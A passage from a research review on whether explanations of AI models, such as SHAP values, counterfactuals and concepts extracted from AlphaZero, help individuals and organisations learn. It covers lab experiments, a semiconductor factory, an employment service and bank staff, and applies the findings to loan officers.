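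All six groups did better with the model's help, then fell back to about their original accuracy when it ended. Explanations improved accuracy no more than the prediction alone did, either during the help or afterwards. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction agreed with it 47% of the time, while the two groups who saw similar photographs agreed 63% and 69% of the time.

This was a hard test for explanations. People saw only ten of them, were paid a few cents and never learned which answers were right. The instructions showed a typical photograph of each species, which people could revisit at any time, so the explanations may have had little to add. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of learning. In the property experiment, explanations shifted the experts' beliefs but did not significantly change their accuracy.

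Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a small benefit from counterfactuals. Their 127 participants judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on drinks, weight, gender, time spent drinking and whether the person had eaten. A simulated app calculated the right answers with a standard blood alcohol formula. In training, participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each. In the test, they judged 40 new cases without feedback.

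The groups differed in what came with the app's answer during training:

| Group | Example | Accuracy over both phases |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% |
| Causal | John is over the limit because of the 4 units he drank | 61.4% |
| Control | John is over the limit | 59.0% |

Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Kenny and colleagues report these percentages as results on new test cases, but Warren and colleagues averaged them over training and test.

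Whether this counts as learning is debatable. People answered each training case before they saw its explanation, so any benefit in either phase had to come from explanations of earlier cases, which suggests they learned something. But the counterfactual group's lead did not grow between the phases, and Warren and colleagues conclude that the explanations caused no transfer from training to test. The study also had no test before the training, so the groups may have differed slightly from the start.

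With practice, people in all three groups became clearly better at judging cases that depended on gender or an empty stomach, which have only two possible values. They did not improve on weight, drinks or time. This is a reason for a bank to express lessons as simple categories where it can, such as "more than half the credit limit" instead of an exact balance.

### Understanding one case and predicting the next

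An explanation can help someone understand their own case without helping them predict the outcome of other cases. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 people in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One group got no explanation. Another got a readable scorecard that added up points for each feature. The other two got post-hoc explanations of a neural network, one group as Shapley values and the other as counterfactuals. The scorecard and the neural network were about equally accurate on the underlying German credit data.

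Participants rated how well they could predict the algorithm's decision on another application, then took short tests. Some questions were about their own case, such as whether their years of employment had counted for or against them. Others were about other cases, such as what would happen if they owned life insurance instead of a car, or had more approved loans in the past.

| Explanation | Felt able to predict other cases (1 to 7) | Correct answers about other cases (out of 2) | Correct answers about their own case (out of 2) |
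|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Readable scorecard | 5.02 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| Shapley values | 4.31 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.16 |

People who saw Shapley values understood their own case best, but the values hardly helped them with other cases. This makes sense because Shapley values list the contributions to one score and don't show what a different input value would have contributed. People who saw counterfactuals did worse on other cases than people who saw no explanation, yet felt more able to predict them. Only the scorecard group scored above 1, the average score from guessing between the two possible answers.

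The test gave the scorecard an advantage, because the counterfactuals mentioned only the size and length of the loan, while the questions about other cases concerned property and past loans. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything else, and a refused applicant would have the same problem. The questions also tested knowledge of the algorithm, not of who repays loans, and people answered them straight away. The result still supports Rudin's case for interpretable models for staff who need to know how a model treats different applicants.

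Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty argue in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2023) that one of the main risks of simplified explanations is that people feel they understand without actually learning. They suggest designing explanations as learning aids that make people think further, and testing them against agreed learning goals. They add that people might sometimes learn more from being told a model's limits or trying out different inputs than from an account of its algorithm.

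### Explanations without the answer

People may not learn from a model's explanation if the model also gives the answer, because they can use the answer without reading the explanation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

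The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who went from 50% to 67% correct would get 0.34, which is the 17-point gain divided by the 50 points they could have gained. If the score fell, the change was divided by the starting score instead. Three experiments, with between 221 and 268 people each, tested different kinds of help from a simulated AI system. Each experiment also included questions that people answered without AI. After answering, they either found out only whether they were right or got the explanation as well.

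| Help from the AI system | Improvement with the help | Learning | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, but only after the person's own first answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People gave better answers while they had any of the three kinds of help. But they learned more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback in only one case, when the AI system gave an explanation without a recommended answer and they had to work out which meal the explanation supported. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. The finding agrees with earlier research, cited by Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, in which people learned more from producing explanations than from receiving them.

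Deciding first did not help people learn, although it had reduced overreliance in other experiments. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining the explanation with what they already knew.

The conditions favoured learning because the AI system was always right and its explanations were true statements about food rather than descriptions of a model. When the explanation appeared alone, arrows on the screen also drew attention to it. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from this design (0.39) than people who don't (0.26), so it could widen differences between colleagues. The researchers tested only immediate learning.

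To copy the design, a bank would have to hide the risk score and show only which facts raised the score and which lowered it. If it also showed the SHAP values and their starting point, an officer could add them up to get the score. Officers who saw only the reasons might give them too much weight, as players in the investment game did even when they could see the prediction.

The last column of the table suggests a safer option, because people learned just as much when they answered, found out whether they were right, and then read the explanation. A bank could train loan officers this way on old loans whose outcomes it knows. Seeing the outcomes would also give officers some protection against a model that had learned the wrong thing. The players in the investment game did not have that protection.

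Wrong explanations can harm people's performance even after they stop using the AI system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people identified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate while they worked with the AI system and afterwards when they worked alone. Overreliance can't fully account for the later errors, because people no longer had advice to follow.

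People can learn something false even from a faithful explanation if the model has picked up an accidental pattern, as with the bank branch that got the most troubled customers. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite evidence that explaining can hinder learning when people meet misleading patterns like this.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that people can learn something new from a model comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They taught these ideas to four of the world's top grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

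The method had three main steps:

1. Search AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that correspond to a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. Schut and colleagues call such a pattern a concept.
2. Keep only concepts that are new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. It counted as teachable if another AI system could learn it from examples and then do better at a related task.
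3. For each concept, find chess positions in which it matters and use them as puzzles.

Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

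| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 points |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then moved the bishop to that square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster's score for this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four on new puzzles.

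Players did not learn another concept, giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues think the players may have returned to familiar strategies. Players in the investment game similarly went back to relying on agreeableness.

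All four grandmasters improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles. The study had no comparison group that practised without the teaching, and the later puzzles may have been easier. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters played better in actual games. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching "is possible at the highest human level". The results support that modest claim, but they don't show how much an ordinary learner would gain.

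LIME and SHAP explain whichever case comes up by giving weights to features people already know, whether or not the explanation contains anything new. Schut and colleagues instead chose their lessons for novelty and taught each one through several examples, so the grandmasters could see what the cases had in common. The grandmasters also tried each puzzle before seeing the solution, and could check AlphaZero's reasoning by playing through the moves.

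People could also learn far more from AlphaZero than from most models. It plays better than any grandmaster, while the model in the investment game was less accurate than a rule of always investing. The people who learned from AlphaZero were exceptional as well. Discussing an earlier study in which people learned chess from AI explanations, Gajos and Mamykina point out that chess players usually think hard about the game anyway.

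A bank would find the method hard to copy. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, which a vendor may keep secret. The model must also encode something the loan officers don't know, and the officers must be able to check it, which is much harder for a loan than for a chess move.

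## Can explanations spread what a model has learned across an organisation?

Explanations helped one factory find a change that became part of its routine, so what a model has learned can reach a whole organisation. It is much less clear whether it spreads from person to person, because most studies cover only the people who saw the explanation. In one public employment service, explanations seem to have led even the people who saw them to make worse decisions.

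### From a pattern to a shared practice

Suppose the bank's SHAP values suggest that late payments raise an applicant's risk more if the applicant is new to a job. The bank has to take five steps before all its loan officers can act on this:

1. Combine the explanations of many applicants into one general pattern.
2. Check that the pattern is real, and that it is causal if the bank wants to prevent defaults and not just predict them.
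3. Write it as a rule or change a process, for example by having officers ask anyone in the first year of a job about late payments.
4. Pass it on to officers who never saw the explanations.
5. Find out whether those officers adopt it and keep using it.

The second step needs evidence from outside the model, because an attribution does not identify a cause. The third and fourth steps depend on whether the knowledge is tacit or explicit. Wang, Tan and colleagues, in *Responsible Management for AI-augmented Knowledge*, describe tacit knowledge as the mental models, know-how and skills that people develop in a particular setting. Explicit, or codified, knowledge is what someone has put into formal language, so that others can learn it without working alongside that person.

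An officer's sense that an applicant is leaving something out is tacit knowledge, while a scorecard is codified. A SHAP chart falls between the two because it is written down but covers only one applicant. A rule based on the chart is easier to pass on, but it may leave out what an experienced officer knows about when to ignore the rule.

### A semiconductor factory

The best evidence that an organisation can complete most of these steps comes from a Swiss factory of Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes transistor chips. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used SHAP to find out why some batches there contained many faulty chips. The chips go through 200 production steps, but the factory tests their electrical quality only at the end, so the results don't show which step caused the faults.

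The researchers had records of 1,197 batches, with 3,614 measurements such as gas flow, layer thickness and the number of scratches. They also had each batch's yield, the share of chips that passed the final test. To keep the real figures secret, the company rescaled yields so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average was 82.1.

They trained a model to predict yield from the measurements and calculated a SHAP value for every measurement in every batch. They then ranked the production steps with the formula

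importance of a step = sum, over its measurements, of the average of |φ|

where φ is a measurement's SHAP value in one batch. Ignoring the sign keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. For 159 of the 200 steps, the importance was below 0.1. Two steps stood out: an implantation step, which changes how the silicon conducts electricity, scored 4.18, and an etching step, which removes material from the surface, scored 2.30.

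This ranking was not enough to decide what to change, because nobody could set the measurements in those two steps directly. The factory's engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work, so Senoner and colleagues averaged the SHAP values for each machine. In the implantation step, one machine raised predicted yield by 2.4 units on average, while the other two lowered it by 11 to 13. In the etching step, two of the four machines lowered it by about 13.

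The company agreed to test two changes, one at each step. It divided a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon slices from which it cuts the chips, into four groups of six. The groups went through different machines at the two steps and identical conditions everywhere else.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 38.2 |
| Good | Poor | 50.6 |
| Poor | Good | 85.7 |
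| Good | Good | 86.0 |

The better etching machine made a very large difference. For wafers processed on it, the better implantation machine added only 0.3 units. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using the better etching machine, but weak evidence for using both better machines together.

The main result is that yield loss in the group with both changes was 21.7% lower than the factory's past average. The comparison is not with the group that had neither change, which had gone through some of the worst machines. On the rescaled figures, yield rose from 82.1 to 86.0. About half of the past batches had already scored above 85.5, so the improved wafers did about as well as a typical batch. The factory would benefit mostly from avoiding the bad batches that pull the average down, and a single batch can't show precisely how large that benefit is.

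Hitachi ABB then made the method part of its quality management and applied it to a different chip, whose low yield nobody understood. The method identified two etching steps, and the engineers made a change at each. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June.

ETH Zurich's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence* presents a reduction of over 50% as the result of "one experiment", but the figure came from this later rollout, which had no control group, so other changes at the factory could have contributed. The company also chose the product because its yield was low, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway. Still, a fall of that size soon after a targeted change is encouraging.

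### The explanation, the engineers or the experiment

The explanation mainly helped by narrowing 200 steps down to two. For the second product, the company's usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had missed both important steps. Senoner and colleagues also tried a lasso, a linear model that discards weak predictors. For the first product, it kept only one measurement, from the implantation step, and missed the etching step, which turned out to matter far more. It kept no measurements for the second product.

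The prediction model was partly responsible for this, because it could detect combinations that a linear model misses. But on its own it would have produced only predicted yields. SHAP values from a random forest led to the same two machines, so the choice didn't depend on one particular model.

The factory may not have needed SHAP. An engineer could have listed the average yield for every machine at every step without machine learning. Among the batches held out for testing, those that went through both of the better machines had yields 22.7 units higher than the rest, a gap that anyone who looked at those two steps could have seen. Senoner and colleagues compare their method with linear models and a decision tree, but not with such a list.

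The engineers used a ranking of measurements to work out what the factory could change. They also found out why the machines differed. Two of the implantation machines tended to contaminate the wafers with particles, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched them. Knowing these causes made the statistical pattern much more believable, and the factory could use the poor machines for steps where they did less harm. Netland told ETH Zurich that the algorithm finds sources of error, but fixing them still takes expertise and creativity.

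The experiment supplied evidence about cause that past records alone could not, because the poor machines might have happened to receive batches with other problems. SHAP had ranked the implantation step first, but in the experiment the etching machine had the larger effect. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the poor implantation machines more often, and their importance score reflects how often a problem occurs as well as how bad it is.

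So the explanation was most useful for deciding what to investigate. If the factory had changed its machines based on the SHAP values alone, it would have been right in this case, but it would have had no good way of knowing that without the experiment.

The lesson then spread through the production schedule rather than through conversation. A worker who loads wafers doesn't have to understand SHAP, remember the lesson or agree with it, which avoids most of the ways individual learning fails. But a rule to prefer a certain machine doesn't help when the factory buys a new one, unless someone also knows about the scratches.

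The improvement in the second product came from running the method again, not from applying what the factory had learned about the first. The company therefore mainly spread a way of finding problems. This method can only learn from things that have varied. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. The method could not identify this fault because the oven's records contain no better temperature to compare with.

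### Short tips from a learned strategy

Where results depend on people's choices, an organisation has to put the lesson into words. Some useful lessons are short but hard to discover alone. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) mentions hospital doctors who learned from better-performing colleagues to order laboratory tests as early as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether a program could find such tips in records of people's work.

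They tested this with an online game in which players run a kitchen. A player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds, and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the player plays four more rounds with the other two workers.

The program first learned the best strategy for the game. It then considered many simple rules of the form "in this situation, do this". For each rule, it went through the recorded decisions of earlier players, replaced their action wherever the rule applied, and added up

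Q(s, a) = the total reward from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards

The tip was the rule with the highest average total. This favours rules that correct serious mistakes over rules that correct common but harmless ones.

More than 2,300 new players took part in the main experiment, 1,011 of them in the harder version. Each group in that version received a different tip after the chef left:

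| Source of the tip | Tip | Players with a perfect final round |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | None | Under 1% |
| Program | Server should cook twice | 19% |
| Earlier players | Server should cook once | Under 1% |
| Most frequent difference from perfect play | Sous-chef should plate twice | Under 1% |

Players with the program's tip finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, where the fewest possible was 34. Players without a tip needed all four rounds to reach the level that players with the tip had reached in the first round. In the easier version, where players could more readily work out the strategy alone, the tip raised the share of perfect final rounds from 24% to 35%.

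The program's tip worked even though many players ignored it at first. The advice looked wrong because the server is slow at cooking, but the share of players who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Those players also began to use other parts of the best strategy that the tip didn't mention. The tip about plating was also part of the best strategy, but players who received it did worse than players with no tip. They seem not to have known how to fit it into the rest of their plan.

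Players could follow a tip without understanding it. In a further experiment with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some players to follow the program's tip in the first two rounds after the chef left. This raised the share who followed it in the last round by 18%, but saved only about 0.4 steps. A bank that rewards officers for applying a new rule may therefore find that they follow it much more often but make only slightly better decisions.

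The tip from earlier players shows what can happen when people pass on lessons themselves. After the game, these players chose the most helpful tip from a list that included the program's. Most chose a different one, and the best players agreed with them. New players followed this tip more readily than the program's and did better than players with no tip. But it was wrong about how often the server should cook, so it kept them from finding the best strategy. If colleagues tend to pass on advice that sounds sensible, a model's more surprising lessons may be the least likely to spread.

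The game suited the program in other ways. The researchers could calculate the best strategy, nothing happened by chance, and players saw their results within minutes. Players also saw the tip in every round in which it applied, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered it. The tip came without reasons, so its success is better evidence for clear instructions than for explanations of a model.

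### An explanation that conflicted with experience

A public employment service in the European Union gave its staff the explanations and left them to draw the lessons. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment there from October 2019 to June 2020. The service's counsellors have to judge how likely each newly registered person is to stay unemployed for a year or more.

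A model rated this risk as low, medium or high, and counsellors could keep its rating or replace it. In three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and a risk score. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six features with the most relevant SHAP values. The researchers checked in December 2021 who had remained unemployed.

Wan and colleagues used the centres without explanations to find out where the model and the counsellors disagreed. They compared the features that went with a high rating from the model with the features that led counsellors to change a rating. These conflicted on college education. The model tended to rate people with a degree as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower those ratings.

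The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high-risk. When the explanation did not mention college education, counsellors who saw SHAP values were right 3.5 percentage points less often than those who didn't see them. When it did mention college education, the difference was 10.4 points larger, or about 14 points.

Most of the damage occurred when counsellors overrode the model. When college education was among the model's reasons, the coefficients imply that counsellors who overrode it were right about 19 percentage points less often if they had seen those reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew attention to the one feature that seemed wrong and away from everything else that mattered. A counsellor might then reject a sound prediction because of one reason out of six. This is plausible, but the researchers recorded counsellors' decisions, not what they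 looked at or thought.

The harm goes further than the property experts' confirmation bias, because counsellors who saw the conflicting reason made worse decisions than those who never saw it. The explanation revealed the disagreement but gave counsellors no way to settle it, since the screen did not show why a degree might go with longer unemployment and they received no feedback on whether their own judgements had been right.

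The study's most serious limit is that the researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, not individual counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if all three centres with explanations had done worse than all three without, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

Having many cases does not solve this problem, because cases from one centre share the same local job market and staff. Wan and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. If only 1% of the variation in accuracy were due to differences between centres, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, would be about 3.2 times as large as in a calculation that ignores centres (√(1 + 954 × 0.01), with about 955 cases per centre). The standard error of the 3.5-point difference would rise from 1.5 points to about 5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

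The additional 10.4 points are harder to dismiss, because a centre with generally weaker counsellors should do worse whether or not the explanation mentions college education, so that kind of difference largely cancels out. But graduates' job prospects, or counsellors' knowledge of them, may have differed between the two sets of centres. The experiment also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when past experience may have been an unusually poor guide. The result is a warning worth taking seriously, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

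At both the factory and the employment service, the model contradicted what people expected. At the factory, a few engineers examined the pattern, tested it once and changed the process for everyone. At the employment service, each counsellor had to decide alone whether the model was right, with each new client and without a test. A bank could follow the factory's example by having a small group investigate surprising explanations before loan officers see them.

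### People who carry the knowledge

Such a group would act as knowledge brokers, carrying knowledge between groups that would not otherwise share it. Brokers need to understand the model's output well enough to restate it and the work well enough to know what matters, and few people can do both. In interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), finance professionals described explanations that data scientists can read but business staff often find incomprehensible. One interviewee used language models to make Shapley values "just more humanly understandable". Language models may help with wording, but they can't supply the knowledge of the business that the factory's engineers had.

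Senior managers may be harder to convince than other staff, though they might seem natural brokers because they can change how others work. Carter and Hersh (2022), in *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap*, surveyed 685 staff of a large bank before and after they saw a model's predictions of which loans would be late in their final payout. Senior managers and people who knew little about AI were more reluctant to trust the predictions. Some of the staff, chosen at random, also saw Shapley values and measures of the model's performance.

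Staff with this extra information found the predictions more useful but felt they understood them less. That is a poor basis for spreading knowledge, since people are unlikely to explain to a colleague something they don't feel they understand. The charts may also have made staff aware of how complicated the model was, in which case the lower rating was a more accurate measure of their understanding.

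Carter and Hersh report only "some evidence" that the reluctant groups responded more strongly to explanations. An earlier version of their paper, *Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide?*, claimed that explanations made these groups five to seven times more likely to trust the predictions, although trust rose by only 4.5% overall. The later, more cautious wording is safer to rely on. Both versions cover what people said about the predictions, but don't show which managers later used the explanations in their work. The performance measures may also have had as much influence as the Shapley values.

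Staff who must justify a model's decisions act as brokers, whether or not they want to. In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied experts in banking, biotechnology and recruitment who had to present AI decisions to clients but could not overrule them. The experts responded in four ways, labelled masking, showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. Their response, and whether it strengthened or weakened their authority, depended on whether clients recognised their expertise and whether the experts had opportunities to learn.

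Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes masking at a large German bank, which the researchers followed for six years. The bank's AI system decided on loans and gave officers a few bullet points to explain each refusal. It cited an "unstable financial situation" when refusing a customer who had a steady income and no open loans.

Many officers could not understand these reasons but did not want to admit it. Instead, they gave customers familiar ones, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits because of inflation, even when these had not affected the decision. Customers often left confused, and some moved to another bank. By contrast, recruiters at a consumer goods company embraced a tool that predicted which candidates would suit the job.

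Masking is a particular problem for organisational learning because it replaces the model's reasons with old beliefs before anyone else hears them. A new colleague who listened to these officers would learn the bank's traditional rules and think they were the model's. According to Harvard Business Review, employees rarely pass AI outputs on unchanged to customers, managers or colleagues. This evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it doesn't show how often masking happens elsewhere, but people in many jobs have the same motive for it.

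Experts can also learn to work with a model that comes without explanations. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments that used AI for medical diagnosis. The tools often contradicted the professionals' first judgement without explanation, which made the professionals more uncertain. Only one department's professionals consistently used the results in their final judgement. They had developed ways of questioning the tool's result and relating it to what they already knew. This suggests that time and shared habits of checking may matter as much as the explanation, though departments also differ in many other ways.

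Knowledge can also pass between companies. Wang, Tan and colleagues interviewed ten people at SUPCON, a Chinese supplier of AI systems for factories, and at its partner firms. Manufacturers guard their data, so SUPCON tries to carry lessons from one customer to another without sharing the data itself. It runs shops where engineers and industry experts advise customers, and has experts check knowledge from AI against established theory. As a project manager said, "If data cannot be shared, we can transfer experience." These findings are early, and the people interviewed have an interest in the approach. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether production improved for the customers who received the lessons.

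### When an explanation takes too long

Even a willing and honest broker may run out of time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the explainer, a person or an AI system, knows N concepts, and the listener already knows K of them. To explain a new idea, the explainer has to find one of these shared concepts and connect the new idea to it. The explainer doesn't know which concepts are shared, so the two try concepts one at a time.

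The expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1)

If the explainer knows 300 concepts and the listener shares 9 of them, they need 30 attempts on average. With 2 shared concepts they need 100, and with 29 they need 10. For the same number of shared concepts, an explainer who knows more needs more attempts, which could be one reason experts are often poor at explaining their work to beginners.

In Truong and colleagues' formula, the first few shared concepts save the most attempts, and each later one saves less. The formula has no threshold, although they conclude that explanation becomes much easier once shared knowledge passes one. A bank could therefore get most of the benefit from a little training in how the model works.

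The second part of the model shows why people give up. Each attempt takes effort, and each failure makes it seem less likely that the two have much in common. If they initially consider every possible amount of overlap equally likely, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/2 at first, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two, and so on.

If each attempt takes effort worth 15% of the value of a successful explanation, it makes sense to stop after five failures, when the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed has fallen to 1/7, or about 14%. But if the two people share 9 concepts out of 300, five attempts will all fail about 86% of the time. They will then stop, reasonably, before finding an explanation that was possible. People who start out confident that they have something in common will keep trying for longer.

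Truong and colleagues argue from this that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because it can't explain itself in the time available. They consider trust a poor substitute for explanation, since a person who accepts a result on trust can't easily adapt it or teach it to others. They also see one advantage in trust, because people who accept only what they can connect to existing knowledge may never learn anything truly new.

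The result depends on several assumptions, and other evidence bears on most of them:

| Assumption | How it compares with other evidence |
|---|---|
| The listener accepts any logical connection, however long | Counsellors resisted a reason that contradicted their experience |
| Neither side has anything to hide | German loan officers hid their confusion to protect their standing |
| The explainer can put all relevant knowledge into words | Much of what experts know is tacit |
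| Every concept connects directly to every other | Truong and colleagues accept that real knowledge has far fewer connections |
| The explainer has no clue about which concepts are shared | Colleagues usually know something about each other's training |

The first four assumptions make explanation easier in the model than in practice, so Truong and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on how hard it is to explain something. But the last assumption makes explanation harder. A loan officer talking to another loan officer doesn't pick concepts at random, and one question about the listener's background can rule out dozens of useless starting points. The result is therefore not a true lower limit, and it probably overstates the difficulty of explanation between close colleagues.

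The model also assumes that a successful explanation is correct. Truong and colleagues think that AI systems come close to the ideal of an honest explainer because the systems have no motive to withhold information, although they warn that language models can produce convincing but false explanations. The research on faithfulness shows that a system can misdescribe itself without having a motive to do so.

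The model contains no data from people, so it shows that explanation can fail for lack of time, but not how often it does. An organisation also doesn't have to rely on trust when explanation fails. The factory could have tested the two machines without understanding the SHAP values, and the results would have been a good reason to change its schedule. Truong and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend that AI systems earn trust through a record of verified results.

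### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures whether someone who learned from a model's explanation passed that knowledge on to a colleague who then made better decisions. The factory changed a schedule, the kitchen players received tips from a screen, and the counsellors' results concern their own decisions. The field studies describe how people talk about a model's output, but not what their listeners learned. The claim that explanations spread knowledge by word of mouth therefore rests almost entirely on theory.

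A bank with many branches could test this. It could choose 20 of 40 branches at random and show explanations to two officers in each for six months. In the other 20, two officers per branch would see only the scores. The bank would then turn the model off for a set of test applications and compare the two groups of branches on the decisions of their other officers, who had never seen an explanation. With 40 branches, one unusual office would affect the result far less than it could in the employment service.

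The test would need applications whose outcomes the bank already knows, including some where the model found something officers tend to miss. Giving a third group of branches the same lessons as short written rules would also help, since a one-page memo might work just as well as the explanations.
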